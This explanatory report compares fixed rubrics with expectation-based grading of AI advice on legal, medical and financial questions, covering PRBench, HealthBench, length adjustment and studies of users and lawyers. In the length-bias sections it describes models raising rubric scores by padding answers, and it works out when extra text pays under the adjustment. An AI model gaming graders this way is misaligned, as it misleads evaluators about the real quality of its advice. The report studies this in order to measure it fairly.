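# Grading AI Answers to Legal, Medical and Financial Questions: Fixed Criteria and Expectation-Based Evaluation

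## What it means to grade advice by a list or by expectation

People take legal, medical and financial questions to AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to write answers. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Experts can write a list of criteria in advance for a grader to check each answer against. Alternatively, a user or a professional can read the answer and judge whether it meets their expectations of good advice. The two methods can disagree about the same answer, which matters beyond grading because developers also use such grades to train their systems.

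People act on legal, medical and financial advice, and mistakes can do serious harm. A tenant can lose a home because an answer left out the deadline for replying to an eviction claim. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of legal and financial test questions, cites usage figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in which legal and business matters rank among the most common kinds of work that people bring to chatbots. Health advice from language models is already widespread, according to the economics paper *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). In all these fields, several answers may be defensible. For example, two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a client should settle without either having made a mistake.

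Older tests mostly avoided that difficulty by asking only questions with one right answer. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which practising attorneys graded legal work both by rubric and by side-by-side choice, lists several early legal tests of this kind, some of them multiple-choice. An answer key is easy to use and leaves little room for dispute about the marks. But it covers only the final verdict, which is often the smaller part of advice. The user also needs the reasons, the next step, and some idea of what would change the verdict. Sometimes the best reply is a question, because the user left out the fact that decides the matter.

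### One question, graded two ways

Suppose a user asks, "Should I use my emergency savings to pay off a credit card at 24% interest?" The user has $5,000 in savings, earning 4%, and owes $5,000 on the card. Over a year, the card costs $1,200 in interest and the savings earn $200, so keeping both the savings and the debt costs the user $1,000.

On those figures, clearing the card looks obvious. Martin Lewis's *Repay debts or save?* (2026), a guide on the British consumer site MoneySavingExpert, argues for it even when the savings are the user's emergency fund. If no emergency comes, the user is $1,000 a year better off. If a $5,000 emergency comes after a year, the user puts it on the cleared card and ends up with no savings and $5,000 of debt. A user who had kept the savings and spent them on the emergency would end up in the same position, but would also have paid a year's interest on the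 card.

The argument works only if the card is still open when the emergency comes and the emergency is something a card can pay for. Lewis acknowledges that the card company may withdraw the credit, but says this is rare. The second condition is harder to dismiss. *Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied Americans who carry card debt while holding cash. They paid more than 80% of their bills, by value, from bank accounts and could not have used a card for them. Someone with an empty account who loses their job may be unable to pay the rent. MoneyHelper, a guidance service backed by the British government, recommends paying off expensive cards as long as you can still get money in an emergency. It also recommends paying court fines, council tax and child maintenance before anything else.

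So a careful adviser could defend "yes", "yes, if" or "keep some back". If the answer key is "yes", an answer that tells the user to pay off the card and then cut it up would also get full marks, even though Lewis's own argument rules out that advice.

A rubric replaces the key with a list of criteria, usually with points, which its authors fix before anyone grades the answer. Each criterion is one item that a grader marks met or not met. For PRBench, whose scoring follows that of the medical benchmark HealthBench, experts gave every criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a good answer would not do. A rubric in that style for the savings question might look like this:

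| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the card charges far more than the savings earn | +8 |
| Tells the user to check how they would get money in an emergency | +9 |
| Tells the user to hold back cash for rent and other bills that cannot go on a card | +6 |
| Warns that the card company may withdraw the credit | +4 |
| Tells the user to settle debts with graver consequences first, such as court fines | +4 |
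| Tells the user to empty the savings account and close the card | −8 |

An answer that does the arithmetic and mentions the rent, but meets no other item on the list, earns 14 of 31 possible points. The list is a case-specific rubric, written for one question. With a generic rubric, graders apply the same items, such as accuracy and clarity, to this question and to thousands of others.

People without a list would grade the same answer against what they expect. The user probably expects a straight reply in plain words, and may well expect to hear that some of the savings should stay where they are. In *Experiment suggests people pay down debt but keep savings cushion*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told 551 people about an imaginary Mr. Green with $5,000 of card debt, and varied how much he had saved. Over 90% in every version put some of his savings toward the debt, but most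 cleared it completely only when he had saved twice what he owed. A user who shares the instinct to keep some savings may mark down an answer that follows Lewis, even if its arithmetic is sound.

An adviser reading the same answer would instead check whether the user was asked about income, rent, other debts and early repayment penalties, or at least told that they matter. The adviser would also look for an explanation of when the recommendation would reverse, and might accept three dull paragraphs that the user would not finish reading.

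### Stated expectations, overall judgments and side-by-side choices

Expectation-based evaluation means judging an answer by whether it meets what users or professionals expect of good advice. The term is not settled, and it covers three measurements that are easy to confuse.

Researchers can collect stated expectations by asking people what they expect, either before they see an answer or separately from it. *Patient expectations for management of chronic non‐cancer pain*, a systematic review, uses a classification that separates predicted expectations, about what will happen, from normative ones, about what ought to happen or is deserved. Someone who predicts an answer full of disclaimers may be delighted with a passable one about the credit card but, if asked what they deserve, may describe advice fitted to their own rent and income. The classification also includes unformed expectations,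 which are hard to capture with a questionnaire because people have not put them into words.

An overall judgment is one grade for the whole answer, such as four out of five, given without a list of criteria. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. Yang and colleagues trace the case for this method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing alone. But choosing between two answers doesn't show how good either one is, since the better of two bad answers still wins. Akyürek and colleagues add that public rankings built from such choices are coarse and hard to interpret.

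One person can give three different verdicts on one answer. Suppose the user says beforehand that good advice would leave them some cash. They then read "yes, clear it today" and give it four out of five because it is clear and confident. Next they see a second answer that mentions the rent, which they hadn't thought of, and they prefer it. The first answer has failed the stated expectation, done well on the overall judgment and lost the comparison. *Patient Satisfaction in Medicine and Dentistry*, a literature review, similarly found that expectations account only poorly for differences in patients' satisfaction. A result about one of these measurements is therefore weak evidence about the others.

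Rubrics and expectations aren't cleanly separate either, because a rubric records what its authors expected of a good answer when they wrote it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a type meant to capture what users expect but never say. The savings rubric above gives nine points for thinking about emergencies because its author agrees with MoneyHelper on that point. A stricter follower of Lewis might drop the six points for holding back cash, or make them negative. If landlords everywhere began to accept credit cards without a fee, the criterion about rent would be out of date, but graders would still mark down answers that didn't meet it.

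A grader's overall impression of a piece of work also affects the marks they give on individual criteria. Yang and colleagues cite research on this tendency, known as the halo effect.

The methods still differ in that rubric writers choose their criteria before they see the answer, while a grader without a rubric can respond to what the answer contains. Suppose an answer suggests moving the debt to a card with an interest-free introductory period, which could remove most of the cost of waiting. The rubric above has no points for that suggestion, but an adviser grading without a rubric could give credit for it. Another adviser could overlook the suggestion, or favor an answer because of its tone.

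### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Users' own judgments are an unreliable way to grade advice, because buyers of advice often cannot tell how good it is. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, with wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Advice is often a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. The term goes back to the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973.

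Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain how this comes about. The customer can see whether the problem has gone away but, if it has, cannot tell whether the service was appropriate or excessive. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, count doctors, lawyers and financial advisers among the sellers of such goods. They describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. An ordinary patient who saw one of those 50 would have had little reason to be suspicious.

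Economists study these markets largely because sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance. But the ignorance remains even when the adviser is honest and earns no commission. Suppose a chatbot tells the user to keep all the savings, and no emergency comes. The user feels safe, and the card statement doesn't show that $1,000 of the interest came from poor advice. If the chatbot instead tells the user to empty the account and again nothing goes wrong, the user is also pleased, but may only have been lucky.

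Surveys of human advice have the same limit. In a 2024 survey by the FCA, the British financial regulator, 87% of consumers found the advice they had received clear and understandable, and 85% were confident in it. Clients are good judges of whether they understood the advice, and advice they can't understand is of little use to them. But advice can be clear and inspire confidence and still recommend the wrong thing.

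### Validity and reliability

This doubt about satisfaction concerns validity, which is how far a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Reliability, a separate property, is how little the score changes with the grader or the occasion. If ten graders all mark down any answer shorter than 200 words, their scores will agree closely but may measure little besides word count.

A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers and not from the graders:

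ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from graders and chance)

If the answers account for 8 units of variance and the graders and chance for 2, the ICC is 0.8; with perfect reliability it is 1. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's scale, on which a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. The average of several graders is usually more reliable than a single grader, so a report has to make clear which its figure describes. The ICC also depends on the answers, and if they are all about equally good, it can be low even when the graders are careful.

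Validity is much harder to establish. Yang and colleagues point out that each grading method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for testing the other. Researchers therefore use indirect checks. Agreement between graders is the easiest to obtain, but graders can agree because of surface features. Some researchers look for an outside sign of quality, such as the result of a court case, though a strong brief may lose because the facts were bad. Others deliberately produce better and worse answers and see which method ranks them correctly. This test is cleaner but covers only the differences the experimenter thought to include.

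### Language models as graders

Language models now do much of the grading, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. It can work with a rubric, marking each criterion met or not met, or without one, giving an overall grade or choosing between two answers. LLM judges are attractive because they can do more grading than any panel of lawyers would take on. PRBench has 19,356 criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models on it three times each, which comes to more than a million separate marks.

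One of the best-known weaknesses of LLM judges is length bias, the tendency to grade longer answers higher whatever their quality. Human graders can have it too. *FIRE* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, cites earlier findings that LLM judges working without a reference answer are often unstable and highly sensitive to the length of the answer and the wording of the instructions. To address this, it breaks the overall grade into explicit criteria.

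Grading against a list of criteria should reduce the advantage of long answers, since a judge looking for a specific item, such as a warning about the card company, has less reason to be impressed by length. Some advantage remains because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a writer who lists every consideration will meet some by accident. Negative criteria, which take points off, can counter this. For example, one in PRBench penalizes an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

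## How fixed rubrics are written and scored

A case-specific rubric is written for a particular question, so the choice of questions determines much of what the scores can show. For the benchmark PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues commissioned 500 legal and 600 financial questions from 182 professionals. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years of experience. Both groups supplied questions that mattered in their own work or that clients had asked them, and the organizers discouraged exam-style questions.

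Nearly half of the legal questions and a quarter of the financial ones are written from the perspective of a user without training in the field. For about 30% of the questions, the expert first exchanged messages with an open-source model, and the answer to the final question should take that exchange into account. The experts also included hints about the country or state when location mattered. Without such hints, lawyers in two different states could write correct but incompatible rubrics for the same eviction question.

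HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is much larger, with 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI worked on it with 262 doctors from 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Language models generated most of the conversations, according to a comparison of the two designs in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. This made broad coverage practical, but a model writing as a worried parent may produce tidier messages than a real parent would. HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, has only 525 conversations, drawn from real chats in which clinicians wanted help with writing, research or a patient's care. Some are red-teaming conversations, in which the user deliberately tries to get a bad answer.

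HealthBench and PRBench each have a "Hard" subset. PRBench's contains the questions with the lowest average scores across the tested models. Such a subset keeps a benchmark useful as models improve, but a score of 40% on it doesn't mean the model fails 60% of ordinary users.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

For each question, the expert lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which applies the benchmark to a medical assistant, describes each criterion as targeting a specific expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the user to more urgent care when necessary.

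PRBench requires each criterion to be correct, test only one thing, and contain all the information the grader needs. Each must also be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. Together, the criteria should cover every aspect of a perfect answer without counting anything twice.

The savings question shows what these rules exclude. "Gives sensible advice about emergencies" isn't objective, since graders will disagree about what is sensible. "Gives the correct annual interest" requires the grader to calculate the interest, so the criterion should state the figure: "States that the card costs $1,200 a year in interest." Including both "Says the card is expensive" and "Says the card costs more than the savings earn" would penalize the same omission twice.

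The rules are harder to follow together than one at a time. Splitting a piece of advice into three small criteria makes each one easier to mark, but triples the weight of that advice unless the writer lowers the points for each to match. PRBench's rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria each, with a median of 16 for finance and 17 for law. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation.

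PRBench's experts weighted each criterion by choosing a severity level and then a number within it. Akyürek and colleagues introduced these levels to make the weights more consistent. A "critically important" criterion is worth 8 to 10 points, and an answer that misses it fails to address the question. "Important" criteria (4 to 7 points) add depth or accuracy, and "slightly important" ones (1 to 3 points) are optional refinements. Penalties have three matching levels, ranging from minor digressions (−1 to −3) to errors that make the whole answer harmful or invalid (−8 to −10).

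A second expert then edited each rubric and sent comments to its author, while an automated check looked for breaches of the drafting rules. When the rubrics were complete, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". Experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

That figure is better evidence that the individual criteria are valid than that the rubric as a whole is sound. A reviewer who sees "Tells the user to hold back cash for rent" has little reason to object to it. Noticing that the list contains nothing about tax would take a separate effort, more like writing the rubric again. Agreeing that a criterion is valid also doesn't settle whether it deserves nine points or four.

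### From marks to a score

In both benchmarks, an LLM judge usually checks the answer against each criterion. Akyürek and colleagues tested several judges on answers to 101 questions. They chose OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other and cost less to run.

HealthBench turns the marks into a score with a simple formula:

Score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) ÷ (total of the positive points)

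Suppose a shorter rubric for the savings question has four criteria. The answer does the arithmetic and mentions emergencies, but tells the user to close the card once it is paid off.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the card charges far more than the savings earn | +8 | Yes |
| Tells the user to check how they would get money in an emergency | +5 | Yes |
| Warns that the card company may withdraw the credit | +4 | No |
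| Tells the user to close the card | −6 | Yes |

The answer earns 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 points out of a possible 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, so it scores 7/17, or 0.41. Without the advice to close the card, it would have scored 13/17, or 0.76.

An answer can score below zero because penalties count in the numerator of the formula but not in the denominator. An answer that told the user to close the card and met no other criterion would score −6/17, or about −0.35. A benchmark's score is the average over all its questions, and PRBench, following HealthBench, then limits that average to the range from 0 to 1.

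To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a different formula, which places each score between the lowest and highest possible totals. In the savings example, those totals are −6 and 17, so an answer with 7 points is 13 points above the minimum on a 23-point range and scores 0.57. They changed the formula because, for some questions, every criterion in a category is negative, and HealthBench's formula then fails to separate the models. Under the new formula, however, a blank answer would score 6/23, or 0.26, because it incurs no penalties. Since the same marks can produce a score of 0.41 or 0.57 depending on the formula, a comparison between two benchmarks means little unless both use the same one.

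Both formulas let good points make up for bad ones, which *ClinConsensus* calls compensatory scoring. The savings answer keeps its 13 points for arithmetic and prudence even though it tells the user to get rid of the card they would need in an emergency. Those strengths would not make up for the missing card if a client followed the advice. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold and gives an answer credit only if it covers enough of the criteria together.

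*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on lung cancer, fails a whole answer for one critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take. If the savings rubric classed closing the card as a critical error, the score would drop from 0.41 to 0. This rule suits fields in which one mistake can undo otherwise good advice. But it also makes the score depend heavily on which errors are classed as critical and whether the judge detects them.

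A judge can also read the whole list of criteria and give a single score instead of adding up points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the South Korean internet company NAVER, calls this "implicit aggregation" and calls the usual sum "explicit aggregation". Implicit aggregation combines a rubric with an overall judgment. The judge sees the experts' criteria and can refuse credit for a ninth minor point in an answer that is already too long, but nobody can see exactly how it arrived at the score.

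Explicit scoring lets readers trace a score back to its parts, which is one of its main attractions. HealthBench sorts its criteria into five categories, and NAVER reports the breakdown for Gemma-4-31B-IT, the open model on which it built its own. Without extended reasoning, Gemma scored 23 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, with 73 on communication quality and 9 on context awareness, which includes noticing what the user has left out. Someone reading its answers without a list of criteria would see the good communication at once but could easily miss the question that the model should have asked.

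### Adjusting for length

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safety that accompanied the model's release in September, acknowledges that developers can raise rubric scores by making answers longer without making them any more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate:

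Adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty for every 500 characters over the mark is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the 2,000-character mark. The deduction is 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

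The table gives the length-adjusted scores that OpenAI reports for three of its models, with raw scores in brackets. The GPT-6 Astra scores are those OpenAI issued on September 22, after it found a mistake in the set-up of its first run. HealthBench Consensus is a version of HealthBench that keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
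|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

On the main HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than the newer GPT-6 Astra, 58.4 against 56.9. But its answers were about 550 characters longer on average, and adjusting for length puts it almost two points behind. Which model gives better health advice by this measure therefore depends on how much value is placed on the reader's time. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra leads with or without the adjustment.

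The adjustment is crude because it deducts as much for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters about a dangerous drug interaction. Answers that try to cover everything can also still gain points. Suppose a HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria, all positive and equally weighted. Meeting one more criterion adds about 9 points, while adding 500 characters loses 3. An extra paragraph of that length is therefore worth adding if it has better than a one-in-three chance of meeting another criterion, which isn't very hard for a model that knows roughly what doctors look for.

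Even so, a leaderboard that doesn't adjust for length can mislead badly. NAVER reports a raw score of 51.5 on HealthBench Hard for the reasoning version of its KMed-31B, higher than for any other model in its comparison, including proprietary ones, but adds that the ranking changes once length is taken into account. NAVER also replaced the benchmark's original grader with GPT-5-mini, so its 51.5 isn't comparable with OpenAI's 34.2 for GPT-6 Astra. This problem will recur, because anyone can run the test, and laboratories apply the same criteria with different judges and different treatments of length. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, for example, is a version for an open-source evaluation package.

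OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, the point beyond which differences between models mostly reflect noise in the grading. Scores are only in the high fifties, so if OpenAI is right, much of the gap between 58 and 100 is due to something other than bad advice. A likely cause is disagreement among the physicians who wrote and checked the criteria. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress, because gains on it predicted gains on the company's other, private tests much better than gains on the original did.

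PRBench's published scores for law and finance date from 2025 and cover models that are now well behind the best. The top scores were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law, or 0.39 and 0.37 on the Hard subsets, where OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led. PRBench doesn't adjust scores for length but does plot the two against each other. Three models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best performers' answers, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched several wordier models in finance with much shorter answers. So length helps a model under a rubric, but length alone is far from enough for a high score.

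### Broad criteria for every question

Writing 17 criteria for one question is slow and expensive, and the criteria can't be reused for the next question. Generic rubrics avoid this expense by applying the same broad criteria to every answer. In its 2025 report on legal research tools, the evaluation company Vals AI used three: accuracy, authoritativeness (whether the answer rests on suitable legal sources) and appropriateness.

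*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, uses a generic criterion for the quality of the whole conversation. The judge rates it from 1 to 5, considering clarity, brevity and neutral tone, among other things. An assistant gets a 1 if it is consistently uninformative, buries the key information in words, is so brief that it seems dismissive, or is openly judgmental about the patient's choices. The levels are cumulative, so an assistant can't get a 4 without meeting the requirements for 2 and 3. If the conversation is too short to assess, the judge gives it a 4.

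A scale like this works for questions that nobody anticipated, which no case-specific rubric can do, but the grader has to supply most of the expertise. "Accuracy" covers an answer that omits the filing deadline in an eviction case, but only a grader who already knows the deadline will mark the answer down for it. A case-specific criterion that states the deadline lets a much less knowledgeable grader, or a cheaper model, catch the omission. A broad criterion is therefore closer to an overall judgment than to a checklist, even though its wording is fixed in advance. Fixed wording can also produce the same score for different reasons. Under the rule about short conversations, two assistants may both get a 4 for communication, one because it communicated well and the other because it hardly spoke.

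### Who should write the criteria

HealthBench and PRBench both rely on experts, which makes sense because a practising lawyer, for example, knows which omissions get clients into trouble. But Chen and colleagues object that rubrics written by hand, including HealthBench's, are subjective and hard to produce in large numbers.

The charge of subjectivity is most serious for the weights. An expert can usually explain why an answer should warn that the card company may withdraw the credit. It is much harder to explain why the warning is worth four points rather than six, and a rubric normally contains only the number. In the savings example, the penalty of −6 falls within PRBench's "detrimental" level, which runs from −4 to −7. Another author who agreed about the severity of the mistake could have chosen −4, giving the same answer a score of 0.53, or −7, giving it 0.35.

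Across a thousand questions, much of this arbitrariness should cancel out, as one author's harsh penalty offsets another's mild one, but habits shared by a whole profession will not. If doctors generally give too many points for advice to see a doctor, a larger benchmark will measure that preference more precisely but won't correct it.

Chen and colleagues propose taking criteria from clinical guidelines, the recommendations that medical bodies publish after reviewing the research. For their lung cancer benchmark, they started with one American guideline. They added the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further round of citations, then froze the collection.

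For each question, a language-model agent identifies the relevant patients, treatments and outcomes. It searches for evidence first in the guideline, then in systematic reviews, then in randomized trials and finally in weaker studies. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for instance to a broader group of patients. It then drafts an answer from the evidence and extracts criteria from that answer. It sorts the positive criteria into what an answer must, should or could usefully include, and the negative criteria by how much harm the errors they describe could cause. The resulting set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, with citations that doctors can check.

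Citing evidence for the criteria is an improvement on an expert's unexplained judgment, but it helps less with the weights than with the content. A citation can show that a follow-up scan after six months is the standard recommendation, and the quality of the evidence is some guide to how firmly an answer should insist on it. Classifying the scan as a must-have or a should-have still requires a judgment, which GAPS leaves to a language model.

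Those who favor expert judgment usually reply that guidelines don't cover every case, and GAPS contains good examples. One question asks how to manage a particular type of small lung nodule in a woman in her second trimester of pregnancy, for which no guideline gives direct recommendations. Only seven of the 92 questions involve this kind of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues dropped a case when the agent's evidence supported no part of a decision. That rule is sensible for building a defensible rubric, but it removes the situations in which a patient depends most on a doctor's judgment.

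GPT-5, the best model Chen and colleagues tested, scored 0.72 on questions of fact and 0.45 on uncertain questions, where every other model scored below 0.35. The researchers attribute the drop to weaknesses in the models' reasoning, which surely explain some of it. But the rubric for uncertain questions also relies on inference from incomplete evidence, so an answer may lose points for a different but equally reasonable inference.

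The gaps are even wider in law and finance. Statutes and court rules can settle a filing deadline or a tax allowance, but no official document settles PRBench's questions about whether to sue or go to arbitration, or how a company should allocate its funds. Even where published guidance exists, it may conflict, as MoneyHelper's and Martin Lewis's does on the savings question. Guidance also varies from place to place. *ClinConsensus*, which uses cases localized to Chinese practice, notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China.

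Developers who need thousands of rubrics increasingly have a language model write them without an expert or a guideline. NAVER used the model Kimi-K3 to write rubrics for 10,000 simulated consultations, twice the number of conversations in HealthBench. Kimi-K3 was given only the conversation and produced a list of weighted positive and negative criteria, much as a physician would.

Some evidence suggests that model-written rubrics capture part of what doctors look for. When NAVER trained a model to score well on criteria written by Kimi-K3, the model's raw scores rose by about 12 points on both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, whose criteria physicians wrote. A gain that large would be surprising if the two sets of criteria had little in common. But raw scores favor long answers, so a model that had learned to write more would also have gained on both tests.

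The evidence from GAPS is more indirect. Clinicians compared its automatically generated questions with questions written by people and preferred the automatic ones more than half the time. But a good question can have a poor rubric, so this is at best weak evidence that the same system writes good criteria.

Another worry is that one model may have several roles in the same test. Kimi-K3 wrote both NAVER's rubrics and the sample answers used earlier to train NAVER's model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the patient cases for GAPS and rated how well the evidence supported them, and Chen and colleagues then tested it alongside other models. These overlaps may not have distorted the results. But if a model lacks the information that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, it will omit the danger from both its answer and its rubric, and the answer will get full marks.

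## How expectations are collected and turned into a standard

Few users can readily describe good advice about credit cards. If asked, they will probably say that it should be accurate and clear, which is too vague to help a grader much. Researchers therefore use interviews, ranking exercises, workshops on sample cases and surveys about invented situations to find out what users expect, and the choice of method affects what they find.

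### What people with legal problems asked for

In *Measuring What Matters*, Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, describes a study of what makes an answer to a legal question good. In interviews, 46 community members tried AI legal help tools and discussed how useful and trustworthy they found them. Another 21 participants, all legal professionals, ranked possible criteria by importance. Legal experts also rated real AI answers and noted common faults.

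According to the Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, the researchers began with 22 possible criteria for a ranking exercise, including plain language, empathy, correct deadlines, citations to statutes and referrals to organizations that can help. In 2023, Hagan published the first reactions to them from legal aid lawyers, courthouse self-help staff and people who run legal help websites. The lab has since revised the list through further interviews.

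Interviews can bring up things the researcher never thought of. A tenant might mention that they can't use a printable form because they have no printer. But 46 interviews can't establish how common such a problem is. Rankings make people choose between qualities they would otherwise all call important, but only among the items on the list. They also don't show how much more one item matters than the next. Someone who ranks citations twentieth out of 22 may still reject any answer that cites an invented case.

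Hagan's main conclusion is that accuracy is necessary but people also need to know what to do next. An answer that the landlord is breaking state law may be correct without telling the tenant what to do about it. Hagan prefers an answer that tells the tenant to file a response, gives the short deadline (often seven days, though it varies) and links to the county's forms and a local legal aid service. Hagan would accept slightly less precision if the answer included usable steps.

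How much imprecision matters depends on what the answer is imprecise about. In the same study, the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as wrong deadlines or court names, and partly true answers were more dangerous than completely wrong ones because users tend to trust answers that sound authoritative. A loose paraphrase of a statute may do no damage, but a wrong deadline can lose the case. Hagan's preferred answer addresses this risk by telling the tenant that the seven days may not apply to them.

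Both the users and the professionals gave citations a low priority. Most users don't read them, although some use them to check an answer or to show a landlord that they know their rights. Vals AI, by contrast, made suitable legal sources one of its three criteria for legal research tools. The two positions are compatible because a lawyer who must cite authority in a filing has different needs from a tenant who must find the right form.

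Hagan's most useful example is advice that is correct but risky. In many states, tenants may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs, but a tenant who does so may face a retaliatory eviction case, may not qualify, or may lose in court after missing a strict procedural step. Hagan therefore wants the answer to state the right, warn that using it could lead to eviction, and refer the tenant to a tenants' organization before they try it alone. An answer without the warning would get full marks under a rubric that tested only whether the law was right, and it might be just as pleasing to a tenant who hoped to hear they could stop paying. Someone who has seen rent withholding go wrong therefore needs to help write the standard if it is to include the warning.

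Hagan also found that too many warnings do harm. "Consult a lawyer before taking any action" discourages people who can't get a lawyer and may lead them to do nothing. Yet the lab's list includes a criterion for this kind of disclaimer, with a note that lawyers and regulators routinely regard such warnings as essential. The rent warning is more useful because it names a specific danger and a place to get help. Interviews and ratings can only show that people find blanket disclaimers discouraging or expect others to, so researchers would have to track what happens to tenants over time to show that these disclaimers cause them to miss deadlines.

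The lab separates criteria about what an answer covers from criteria about whether its content is right. A person or a machine can check the first kind, such as whether the answer lists clear steps, without knowing any law. The second kind includes "no misrepresentations of procedure", which only someone who knows the procedure can check. An answer with five clear steps and the wrong deadline meets the first criterion but fails the second. Clear steps, the quality users asked for most, are therefore fairly easy to grade, but the grade is of little use unless an expert has also checked the steps.

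### What lawyers wanted AI to leave out

Lawyers who discussed similar questions in workshops came to a very different view of next steps. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, including practising attorneys, law professors and law students, for *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*. The researchers prepared 33 cases, taken from a legal advice forum on Reddit and from legal practice, about matters such as housing, employment, family disputes and criminal charges. They also wrote seven possible ways for an AI system to respond, from a content warning or a refusal, through relevant information and help working out the question, to a recommendation of what to do.

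Each expert saw 20 of the cases, picked two to four, and chose a suitable response or wrote their own. They then spent about half an hour explaining their choices to one another. Working through cases led them to raise details that a general question about good legal advice would probably have missed. One participant said the idea of a chatbot giving legal advice made them nervous because so many facts were missing. Others pointed out that recommending a public defender or treatment abroad is no use to someone who can't realistically get it.

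Cheong and colleagues used the discussions to identify 25 considerations that should affect an answer. Some concern the user, such as location, legal knowledge and whether their account is reliable. Others concern the question, the abilities of the AI system, or the effects on the user and on other people. The number of considerations suggests how thorough the discussions were, but not which considerations matter most. The votes are also weak evidence, because twenty people each chose two to four cases, giving 40 to 80 judgments spread over 33 cases that they selected themselves.

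Most of the experts were happy for AI to provide legal information but had reservations about legal opinion. To stay on the right side of that line, participants suggested that an AI system should refrain from four things:

- giving a definitive judgment about the legal consequences of the user's own case
- recommending actions
- predicting whether the user will win
- weighing the risks of an action against its rewards

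For example, an AI answer could say that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it should not say whether a user who drank and then fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car has committed the offense.

This conflicts with what Hagan's participants wanted. Telling a tenant to file a response within seven days recommends an action, and so does "don't withhold rent without help". In financial advice, a rule against weighing risks and rewards would exclude most of what the user with $5,000 in savings wanted to know. The two groups probably disagree partly because they had different comparisons in mind. The experts compared an AI system with a lawyer, who can question the client and is liable for mistakes, but many people with legal problems are choosing between the AI system and no advice at all.

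The questions people ask AI systems are another source of evidence, and they support Hagan's participants. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, published by the British legal charity JUSTICE, includes examples. One user told the system to "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor" and asked for tactical advice. Another described a landlord's claim on their deposit and asked what to do, and a third was scared of going to court and wanted someone to talk them through it. These prompts have an advantage over interviews because nobody wrote them to please a researcher. But a prompt shows only what the person asked for, which may not be what they need. The divorcing user, for example, may need to hear that tactics are the wrong place to start.

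The two groups agree on some things. No workshop votes went to a content warning alone, which fits Hagan's finding about disclaimers. Many of the experts wanted the system to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, and the Legal Design Lab also has a criterion for drawing out missing information. A grader could therefore credit a good follow-up question without taking a side in the dispute over recommendations.

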